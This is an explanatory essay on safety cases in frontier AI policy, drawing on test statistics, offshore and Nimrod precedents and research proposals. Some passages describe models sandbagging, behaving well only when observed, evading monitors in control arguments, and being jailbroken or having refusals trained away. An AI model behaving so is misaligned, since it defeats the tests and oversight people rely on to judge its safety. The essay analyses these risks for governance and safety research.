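# How safety-case language entered Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies, and whether practice followed

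## Finding no danger and showing that a system is safe

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published rules for testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and deciding what protections they need. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in September 2023, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, followed in 2024. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protections. One of Anthropic's first thresholds was a 50% success rate on tasks that test for early signs that a model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. A model that reached it would need the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the next level on a scale that Anthropic based loosely on the safety levels of biological laboratories.

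The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) used two very different standards of evidence for going ahead with a model. Anthropic promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model, "finds no risk of catastrophe". Three pages earlier, it had written that higher safety levels may sometimes require "affirmative evidence of a model's safety (which is generally not possible today)".

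Red-teaming that finds nothing shows directly only that the testers found no danger, whereas affirmative evidence of safety is about the model itself. How strongly the result supports the claim that the model is safe depends on how likely the testers were to find a danger if there was one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in five chance that a new model could give serious help to a weapon-maker, and the model then passes a test that any harmless model would also pass. If a dangerous model would pass only one time in twenty, the chance that this one is dangerous drops to about 1%. If a dangerous model would pass four times in five, the same result lowers the chance only to about 17%. Passing the test is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that someone can show the test would have caught the danger.

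Anthropic meant red-teaming to be a demanding search for danger. It expected world-class experts to spend at least many dozens of hours on each subject, and it distinguished showing that they had failed to draw out the danger from merely committing to look for it. Even so, the condition for release was that the search find no danger.

### What a clean test record supports

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing all n, and the upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming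 to have had no deaths or complications in a series of operations.

At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure show at most that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If the true failure rate were just under 1%, a million requests of the same kind would produce nearly ten thousand failures.

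The bound is even looser when a test has very few tries. In its first tests for autonomous abilities, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it reasoned that developers could probably improve a 10% success rate without much trouble. But a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten tries about 35% of the time. At 95% confidence, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above roughly 26%.

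For tasks with many steps, the same test record can support very different claims. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a test of Google's Gemini 1.0 models that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. The testers split one long task into four stages and ran the model ten times at each, starting from a prepared position. It failed all forty runs. At 97.5% confidence, this record supports up to 185 real-world attempts at single stages before the model's chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, provided every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports only ten attempts.

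Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Some safety-critical equipment on civil aircraft has to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running a single unit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed twenty years of argument about such requirements. They observed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that this shifted the doubt to whether the test rig and the means of judging its results deserve trust.

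Jones and colleagues get more out of a small test by estimating, for each query, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny and the harmful answer never appears. They then extrapolate from the worst queries in the test set to the worst ones likely in a much larger deployment. Using 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure for 86% of their misuse forecasts. This improves on counting failures, but it still requires the test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution.

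### Where the arithmetic breaks down

That requirement is hard to meet for a general-purpose model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Evaluators may put less effort into finding them than users collectively will after release, so a rate measured during testing may not hold afterward. The stage-by-stage method has a similar problem. Its upper bounds hold only if a model is at least as likely to succeed from the prepared positions as from the positions it reaches by itself, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the test does not check this.

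Testers can also fail to draw out an ability the model has. Better prompts, extra training, and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and plan) can all raise performance a good deal. Safety training has the opposite effect. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model may refuse to help with a dangerous task that it is able to do, so the tester records a false negative. Someone who stole the model could train the refusals away and would have months to experiment. Anthropic also conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

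The hardest case is a model that behaves differently because it is being tested. It might sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability, or it might behave well until it sees a good opportunity not to. Anthropic raised the possibility of sandbagging for future models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. If a model does either, whatever makes it hold back on the first trial would also make it hold back on the three-millionth. The trials are then no longer independent, so running more of them adds almost no evidence, and the tester needs some other reason to believe the results.

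### The parts of a safety case

A safety case sets out those other reasons. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an argument, made in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The nuclear power and aviation industries have used safety cases for decades. A complete one has a top claim about the level of risk, sub-claims that together imply it, evidence for each sub-claim, a description of the setting in which the argument holds, and an honest account of the remaining doubts.

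Suppose a developer wants to release a model and argues that it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The top claim needs a number, or at least a standard. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues consider the risk unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event that kills a thousand people is one in ten million or more. The case might cover twelve months of access through the developer's own servers, with an allowance for improvements in prompting and scaffolding over that time. Once improvements use up the allowance, the case lapses and the developer has to write a new one. The sub-claims below follow the steps Clymer and colleagues lay out for this type of argument, including their example of a harmless stand-in test, a set of questions related to weapon development. The evidence is invented for illustration.

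| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the ways a real attacker would use the model | A study by biosecurity specialists, with outside review | Attackers may think of something the specialists did not |
| A model that does badly on the test questions could not give serious help in any of those ways | A written account linking the questions to the steps an attacker would need | The questions may measure textbook recall and miss practical guidance |
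| The model answers fewer than half the questions correctly, even after extra training on worked answers | Test scores and training records | The score may sit close to the line |
| That extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it | The same training recovers abilities that the developer had deliberately hidden in another model | The training data may be too thin, or an advanced model may resist the training |
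| The model will not gain the ability during the twelve months | Forecasts of progress, a margin below the line, and repeat tests | A new kind of scaffolding may add more than the forecast allows |

The clean test result fills only the third of the five rows. Without the other four, the case would be just a report that the testers found nothing. Those four rows contain the argument that the result would have looked different if the model had been dangerous, and that it will stay true for as long as the developer needs it to. They are also the weakest part of the argument. If the five sub-claims were independent and the developer were 90% confident in each, it could be only 59% confident that all five hold. One false sub-claim need not lead to a disaster, and in practice the doubts are probably correlated. Still, it is difficult to see how a case built from judgements like these could reach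 one in ten million, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

Safety cases have critics in the industries that already use them. A developer writing one has more incentive to look for supporting evidence than for gaps, and a reviewer may not notice a hazard that the document leaves out. Charles Haddon-Cave, who analysed the crash of a Nimrod MR2, a British military aircraft, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose using both kinds of case. The developer argues that the system is safe, a competent outside group argues that it is not, and the evaluators decide after hearing the two arguments. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases reduce accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective.

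### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

The weapon example is an inability argument, which is an argument that the model is not capable of causing the harm in any realistic setting. Clymer and colleagues distinguish it from three other kinds of argument, and illustrate all four with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. In the inability version, the robber is an infant and so can't steal it.

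A control argument claims that monitoring, filters or isolation prevent a model from causing harm that it might be able to cause without them. The developer has to assume that the model and some of its users are trying their best to get around these measures, and then show that a red team playing their part cannot do it. The developer also has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, since a thief could run the model with no restrictions.

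In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that a system has both the ability and the opportunity to cause harm, but argues that it will not. The developer must show that good behaviour in testing will continue in use. This raises all the difficulties discussed in the previous pages, and some failures may also be too rare for testers to see. Clymer and colleagues compare these failures to a brake cable that never snaps in testing but is bound to snap somewhere once enough cars are on the road. Car makers address this by fitting independent brakes, and a developer could have several models check one another. This helps less if the models share a weakness or act together.

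Deference means trusting the head of the security firm when they say the diamond is secure. With AI, people rely on the judgement of an AI adviser after separately showing that the adviser is at least as reliable as a human expert. In 2024 the authors thought existing systems fell far short of this standard.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four kinds of argument roughly in that order as models improve. They rated capability tests, the basis of inability arguments, highly for practicality and for the confidence they can give, but poorly for how far they extend to stronger systems. A model able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by its economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Control arguments remain usable for longer but have a similar limit. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that both arguments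 depend on the model's capabilities staying below some level, and that once a model matches human experts, a red team can no longer claim to represent the worst the model could do. Developers then have to rely on trustworthiness arguments, and Clymer and colleagues thought that conservative ones for advanced systems would need fundamental research advances.

### Who has to convince whom

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If those who fear harm must demonstrate a danger to prevent a model's release, a weak test works in the developer's favour. A safety case puts the burden on the developer. Buhl and colleagues describe the starting assumption as that the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise, so a developer with only a weak test can't release the model. How much difference this makes depends on who has to be convinced, because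 a developer that writes the case, reviews it and makes the decision could set whatever standard it likes.

A frontier safety policy does not by itself place the burden of proof on either side. It applies to all of a company's most capable models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. A developer could structure a safety case around its policy by arguing that a model falls below every capability threshold, or that the promised protections are in place. Buhl and colleagues consider this insufficient because it shows only that the company has followed its own rules. The developer would also have to justify the thresholds and explain why a model just below one is safe to release.

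## How to tell a change of practice from a change of words

A company can start calling its test reports safety cases without changing how it tests its models or decides to release them. Five checks help to tell whether its practice has changed too.

| Test | Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | What happens if the developer can't make a convincing case? | The developer holds the model back, or keeps stronger protections on it, until it can | The developer goes ahead unless someone demonstrates a danger |
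| Timing | Did the developer write the case before the decision it supports? | The people deciding had the case while they could still say no | The developer wrote the case to explain a decision it had already made |
| Argument | Can a reader find the claims, the evidence and the strongest doubts? | A reader can follow why the evidence supports each claim, and what would undermine it | The document is a list of test results under a new title |
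| Outside check | Can someone independent see enough to disagree? | An outside reviewer reads the case and the main evidence, and is free to object | The reviewer sees only a summary, or approves the case unread |
| Consequence | Did a release, a safeguard or a training run change because of the case? | The developer changed something and can trace the change to the case | Every decision is the one the developer would have made anyway |

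A company can pass some of these tests and fail others. It might write an excellent argument a month after the release, or write one before the release but show it to nobody. A company that fails all five could still release a harmless model, because the tests cover only how a company uses its safety arguments. British industry has had safety cases that changed what companies did, and one that changed almost nothing.

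### Piper Alpha and the duty to convince a regulator

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. According to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*, a public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen traced the first leak to simultaneous maintenance on a pump and its safety valve. Cullen also found wider management failings. According to Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*, the platform had no procedure for shift handovers, and its permit system for maintenance was inadequate and often ignored.

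Energy Voice reports that the energy department had overseen both oil production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest. Cullen recommended giving responsibility for safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and requiring a safety case for every offshore installation.

The resulting regulations took effect in May 1993, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) described their first two years in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Each company had to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety, and that it had reduced or would reduce the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. Companies submitted all 216 cases for existing installations by the 30 November 1993 deadline. They could then keep operating for two more years while HSE assessed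 the cases. After that, operating without an accepted case was illegal.

By the end of March 1995, HSE's assessors had sent companies 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before HSE would accept their safety cases, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. In a small sample of cases, about 10% of the notes led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest produced clarifications or further information. Some of the improvements were substantial, such as six replacement mooring lines for a floating platform. The owner of one drilling rig failed to show that the risks to people on board were tolerable, and had not committed to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

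The regime did less well on timing. Companies planning a new installation had to submit a case at the design stage, and HSE was concerned that some of the first thirteen arrived too late for its assessment to have much effect on the project. This was partly because the rules were new, but HSE also saw a trade-off between detail and timing. The details of a design emerge as the work goes on, so a detailed case is almost bound to be late.

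### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Design flaws dating from about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

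British military regulations had required safety cases since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, began the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft in 2001, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed it in 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

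Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. That record had the same weakness as any clean test record, and it wasn't very clean. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, about four months before the team completed the safety case.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards it had listed marked "Open" and 30% marked "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team did not read them carefully, and later rated the fire risk "Tolerable". In a speech to the nuclear industry,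 *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that none of the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the case and that very few knew it existed.

The aircraft's safety case was required by law, set out in a long document and approved by an independent adviser. Checking only for those outward signs would have missed that its authors had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, that the adviser had not read the evidence, and that the fleet kept flying with the hot duct in place.

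*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's description of the Nimrod safety case as "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He also found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He therefore recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house and giving crews and maintainers a major part in the work. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). It rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases".

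The problem also arose outside the armed forces. Haddon-Cave recalled that Cullen, the judge behind the offshore regime, heard similar complaints in his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) made an early attempt to measure the effect of safety cases offshore. It used thirteen safety cases that had enough figures to compare the risk before and after the companies' planned work. Expected deaths across the thirteen installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the figures came from the companies' own safety cases, and the lower one assumed that they would complete the work. Three old platforms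 accounted for 82% of the reduction, and HSE thought that other changes since Piper Alpha had probably contributed.

Its surveys didn't clearly separate causes either. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, but ten of the other twelve mostly credited Cullen's report. Among 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% felt more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks, but the Nimrod safety case had also made people confident.

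Accident records can't easily settle the question, because the worst accidents are rare. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* observes that a few major disasters have driven up the North Sea's fatality figures. Suppose a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha happens once every twenty years on average. The chance of a decade without one is then about 61%, and it would rise to about 78% if safety cases halved the rate. A decade without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases work.

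Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer and prominent critic of safety cases, argues that their supporters have not collected scientific evidence that they work better than the alternatives. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), she pointed out that civil aviation relies on prescriptive rules instead and has one of the best accident records of any industry. Buhl and colleagues count aviation among the industries that use safety cases, which is true at least of British military aircraft. Leveson's example shows that an industry can become very safe without safety cases, but civil aviation differs from offshore oil in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the rules. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to another of her papers, defends the offshore regime as the product of a careful and well-regarded inquiry. That is a reason to take Cullen's judgement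 seriously, but it doesn't provide the missing comparison between safety cases and the alternatives.

Some supporters of safety cases largely agree with her about the evidence. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work, and accounts of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. Better studies would be difficult to run, because few safety cases are public and no company would pay to develop the same system twice to compare two methods. The researchers conclude that the lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail, but they insist that safety cases should be compared with other uses of the same money. Offshore companies had spent an estimated £1.2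 billion to £1.4 billion on complying with the regulations by the end of 1995.

Writing safety cases therefore does not by itself show that an AI company is safer. Habli and colleagues want researchers to study the steps by which a safety case changes what people do. The five tests check for such steps, for example a reviewer raising an objection or a developer delaying a release.

### Judging from incomplete evidence

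HSE's assessors could question a company until they were satisfied. Outsiders judging an AI developer usually have only what it publishes, and the developer may have good reasons to redact details of weapons tests or security. A careful safety case may also leave a decision unchanged because the model was already safe, and a developer may make the right decision despite a poor case. Each test has to allow for these limits, and sometimes the fair result is "unknown".

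The default test is easiest to start from the written rule, which is usually public. The offshore rule had a date and a legal penalty, and the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance has a section on what to do if a safety case concludes that a system is not safe enough. A developer's response to inconclusive evidence is more informative, but the developer may never have faced that situation, or may not have disclosed it. In that case it passes only on paper, which is weaker evidence for an AI company than for an oil company, since an oil company could not rewrite the regulations when a case became difficult to make.

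A developer may finish a safety case before a release and need several weeks to redact it, so late publication is not a failure in itself. A dated internal version, or a reviewer's account of when they received the case, would settle whether it was finished in time. A case completed the day before release could still be in time for the release decision, but it would be too late to influence training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for justifying a finished system on the ground that its developer found no problems with it. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that flight tests are only one part of the safety argument.

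Redaction is less of a problem for the argument test. A developer can withhold the questions in a biological weapons test and still explain what a low score is supposed to prove and why it might not. Those doubts deserve particular attention, because a safety case can explain away uncomfortable facts so that nobody has to redesign the system. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about this kind of "apologetic safety case". A developer that made a sound decision but never wrote down its reasons still fails the test, because readers can't check them.

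An outside reviewer with access to the unredacted case can check it on the public's behalf, provided the reviewer has enough time and expertise and is free to publish a disagreement. Agreement alone proves little, as QinetiQ's signature showed. A list of what the reviewer read, what the developer withheld and which objections remain is much better evidence.

The consequence test is the easiest to apply unfairly. In HSE's sample, only about one note in ten led to a tangible improvement, even under a regulator that could shut installations down. If each note independently had that chance, a case that drew six notes would have a 53% chance of producing no such improvement. One case without a visible effect is therefore weak evidence of a paper exercise, though a long run of such cases is stronger evidence. Changes that a developer makes while writing the case also count, and HSE thought this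 indirect effect might be at least as large as the direct one. The developer still has to connect the change to the case, so a delay it had already planned for commercial reasons would not count.

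## What outside researchers and policy groups asked for

The demand that AI developers carry the burden of proof is older than the companies' safety policies. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote that developers have to establish that their technology is safe, both when they deploy it and for as long as it operates, and that safety researchers do not have to show that it may be dangerous. He did not expect complete proof to be possible in every domain, and he wanted the precautionary principle to apply where it was not.

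Clymer and colleagues later complained that researchers had asked developers for evidence of safety without specifying what it should look like. As an example, they cited a 2023 proposal by Markus Anderljung and others, which called for evidence "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities and controllability".

### Scaling policies and their first critics

ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, put forward a more concrete scheme on 26 September 2023. It was then part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center and became independent that December under the name METR. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group asked each developer to write down which observations would show that continuing is, or "strongly might be", unsafe. The developer would also state which protections it needs to contain catastrophic risks, how it will catch early warning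 signs promptly, and how it will respond to them.

ARC Evals wanted these policies to reliably prevent dangerous situations without being "unduly burdensome" or stopping safe development. It also thought companies could adopt them quickly and regulators could later build on the experience.

Under this scheme, a developer continues until it sees a warning sign. The words "strongly might be" reduce the evidence needed to stop, and the developer has to pay for the tests. But if a weak test finds nothing, the developer may still continue without anyone having to argue that the test would have caught the danger. The scheme can include a safety case but does not depend on one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR lists nine elements it found across twelve companies' policies, and a written safety case is not among them.

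A month later, Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c, criticized the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He compared scaling policies with ISO/IEC 31000, a general risk-management standard, and concluded that they lacked basic components of risk management and let companies promise more than they delivered. He believed nobody could rule out a 1% risk of extinction from ASL-3 models, and suggested "catastrophic scaling" as a more accurate name. He wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and start from established risk-management methods.

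Supporters defended the policies as a first step. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and had helped refine the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even an early policy like Anthropic's reduced risk, because it made protective work urgent and a pause more likely if that work fell behind. He added that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, called the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling". He preferred it to calls for a general pause, which he thought lacked a coherent policy position.

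In a comment reproduced in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggested that people in this debate were confusing the one real policy, Anthropic's, with the ideal policy that people at ARC Evals had in mind. Praise for the ideal is not evidence about the real policy, so the wording of each company's policy matters a lot.

On 24 October 2023, the day before Campos's post, twenty-four researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley described it as a consensus paper on priorities for AI research and governance. In May 2024, the journal *Science* published a later version that included a request for safety cases, which belongs with that year's proposals.

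### From a principle to a procedure

Clymer and colleagues published the first of these proposals on 6 March 2024. Joshua Clymer was at Columbia University, and his co-authors were at Harvard, Cambridge and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. They wanted to make vague requirements usable. A California bill, for example, would have had developers make a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous capabilities, but it left open what assumptions such a finding could rest on. Their procedure for building a case has six steps:

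1. Describe everything the developer wants to deploy, including the models, other software and human staff, and the setting in which it will operate.
2. Replace the broad claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
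4. Divide the system into smaller subsystems, such as one model and the classifier that monitors its outputs.
5. Show that each subsystem, acting alone, is unlikely enough to cause any of the outcomes.
6. Show the same for subsystems that interact.

Dividing the system into subsystems makes the analysis manageable, but the small risks still add up. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a period of deployment. If a developer runs a thousand independent subsystems and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.1%, before counting any interactions between them.

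They also asked the regulators or industry bodies that would judge the case to set lower limits on the probability of worse outcomes, as aviation authorities do. They wanted these bodies to publish guidance on how they will assess a case, and to turn it into fixed standards where they can. After release, they wanted auditors to keep checking whether the argument still holds, and the approval to lapse if new evidence undermines it.

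A fixed standard can condense a safety argument. For example, Anthropic had promised to secure a model's weights if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. Clymer and colleagues reconstructed the reasoning behind this promise as an argument that a model is probably safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if the developer has secured its weights and monitors what it does on the company's servers. Writing the argument out lets critics challenge it, for instance by pointing out that a model that cannot replicate might still help a person build a weapon.

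Clymer and colleagues wanted regulators to fund outside experts to write an opposing "risk case", because developers have a motive to convince themselves that their systems are safe. At least as much expert effort would then go into finding faults as into defending the system. The two sides would ideally argue in person over several rounds. The proposal was modeled on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts vote formally and discussions that reveal no trade secrets go on the public record. It is a serious answer to motivated reasoning, but it assumes a regulator with money and authority. A company that adopts safety cases voluntarily would have to pay the opposing experts itself and listen to them.

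### How much risk is acceptable?

Five days later, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's policy with guidance that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had issued in October 2023. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) focused on the practices they thought essential to reducing catastrophic risk. They praised Anthropic's commitment to pause if its protections were not ready and urged other companies to copy it, but they were less satisfied with the policy's thresholds.

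Anthropic had tentatively suggested that ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, would begin when the misuse risk from AI in some domain equalled the risk from all other sources. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited research putting the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around one in a hundred per year. On that estimate, a model would not reach ASL-4 until AI had added another one in a hundred per year. The most permissive limit they found in other industries, for accidents killing a thousand people or more, was one in ten thousand per year, a hundred times stricter. A relative threshold also lets a company choose the estimate of existing risk that suits it.

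They tentatively proposed an absolute risk limit for ASL-4 within the range that other industries use, and a limit one hundred times lower for ASL-3. Both would apply to a model's risk before any protections. The range runs from one in ten thousand to one in ten billion, so following other industries would not determine the exact number. They wanted a government or industry body to choose it eventually.

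They also asked Anthropic to tell the government when a model reaches a stated level of risk, perhaps the new ASL-3 or ASL-4 threshold. And they wanted outsiders to verify Anthropic's individual test results from ASL-3 onward, instead of waiting for ASL-4.

### Why the developer should carry the burden

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the version that *Science* published on 20 May, contains the clearest argument for shifting the burden of proof. Its premises are:

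1. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot reliably rule one out, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after later improvements to the model.
2. Governments may not be able to build the expertise for reliable testing quickly enough.
3. Developers know their own systems in depth.
4. Companies in aviation, medical devices and defence software already make safety cases.

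Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers should have to demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They ask for structured arguments with claims that evidence could prove false. In each argument, the developer would identify the hazards, describe the protections, show that the system will not cross certain red lines, and model possible outcomes.

Tests of a model's abilities are imperfect, which is a good reason not to assume a model is safe until someone proves otherwise. But developers have to rely on the same tests to show that a model is safe, which makes their task harder. Bengio and colleagues accept this and ask for large safety margins wherever a decision depends on a model lacking some ability.

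Premise 2 also gives reasons both for and against relying on safety cases, because a government that cannot test a model well may struggle to review a case about it. The proposed remedy is for governments to set the risk limits, hire experts and outside auditors, run some independent tests, and hold developers liable for false safety claims. Auditors would have full access to models from the start of development, including the ability to train them further. Liability would help least with the largest catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

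Until regulation is in place, Bengio and colleagues want companies to publish detailed "if-then" commitments, which name the protections a company will add if it finds a given dangerous ability, and to let independent reviewers scrutinise them. ARC Evals had asked for something similar, but Bengio and colleagues treat these commitments as a stopgap.

A strict burden of proof could amount to a ban. If nobody knows how to show that a powerful model is safe, a rule requiring such proof blocks every powerful model, including harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues reply that safety is easier to demonstrate for a system with limited abilities. People who doubt that AI will become very capable should therefore expect the rule to impose little burden. This addresses disagreements over forecasts, but it doesn't help a company with a capable, profitable model that it cannot show to be safe. For exceptionally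 capable systems, Bengio and colleagues accept that the rule may block models, and say governments must be ready to halt development and deployment until adequate protections exist.

### What would count as evidence

In *Affirmative safety*, published in June, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for regulators. A regulator would name the types of risk and set a limit for each. A developer would have to show that its activities stay below those limits before it could develop or deploy a high-risk system. The researchers called this proactive case "affirmative safety" and contrasted it with the absence of clear evidence of danger.

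Akash Wasil had no institutional affiliation. His co-authors included Campos, by then at SaferAI, and David Krueger of Cambridge, who had also worked on the March paper and on the consensus paper. Because of this overlap, the agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence of wide support than agreement among the same number of independent papers would be.

Their illustrative limits were one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI, and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They did not say whether the limits apply per year, per model or per some other unit, which greatly affects how strict the limits are. Clean test records could not establish a risk as low as one in 100,000, because by the rule of three that would take about 300,000 independent deployments without a catastrophe.

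Wasil and colleagues therefore looked beyond test results and proposed three kinds of technical evidence: how a model behaves, how it works internally, and how the developer trained it. One test of internal evidence uses two models that give identical answers on a chosen set of inputs. One model always follows the developer's instructions, while the other ignores them when it infers that the evaluator is not paying attention. The developer has to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. The test could also use a hundred models, with an unknown number of deceptive ones.

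A method that passed would help with models that behave well only when observed, a possibility that ordinary testing cannot rule out. But it would not show whether deception that arises by accident resembles deception that researchers introduce on purpose.

The developer would also have to present evidence about itself. This could include how it protects model weights, an independent assessment of its safety culture like those in the nuclear industry, and emergency plans under which it would notify the government. Some plans might let the authorities stop a dangerous experiment.

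Much of the technical evidence did not yet exist. Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which research on the inner workings of models had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety, and they knew of few formal guarantees for the most advanced systems. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), chaired by Bengio, described methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI as too immature for good quantitative analysis and found no well-established safety-engineering practices for such systems.

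Wasil and colleagues argue that this ignorance is itself a reason to require a safety case, because poor understanding of a system makes it riskier. This is a persuasive argument for caution, but it does not help a regulator decide whether a particular model's risk is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and the proposed limits depend on that distinction.

### Starting before the science is ready

The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, took up safety cases as a research programme. Buhl and colleagues cite a 2024 publication by the institute's Geoffrey Irving, *Safety cases at AISI*, as a sign of government interest and for its research on how to structure safety arguments. Irving was also working with two of them, Marie Buhl and Jonas Schuett, on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Such work helps developers write safety cases but does not require them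 to do so.

Buhl and colleagues' own paper, from the Centre for the Governance of AI in October 2024, has the most detailed demands on companies. Buhl had co-written the earlier comparison of Anthropic's policy with British guidance, and Anderljung, whose 2023 proposal Clymer and colleagues had found vague, was another co-author. They asked developers to:

- write safety cases for their next generation of models
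- commit to not deploying future generations until a case has passed internal review
- assign and train people to write cases and to review them
- begin each case while planning a training run, and keep updating it after release
- share cases with governments, and consider giving redacted versions to outside researchers and the public
- work with other companies and with governments on common methods

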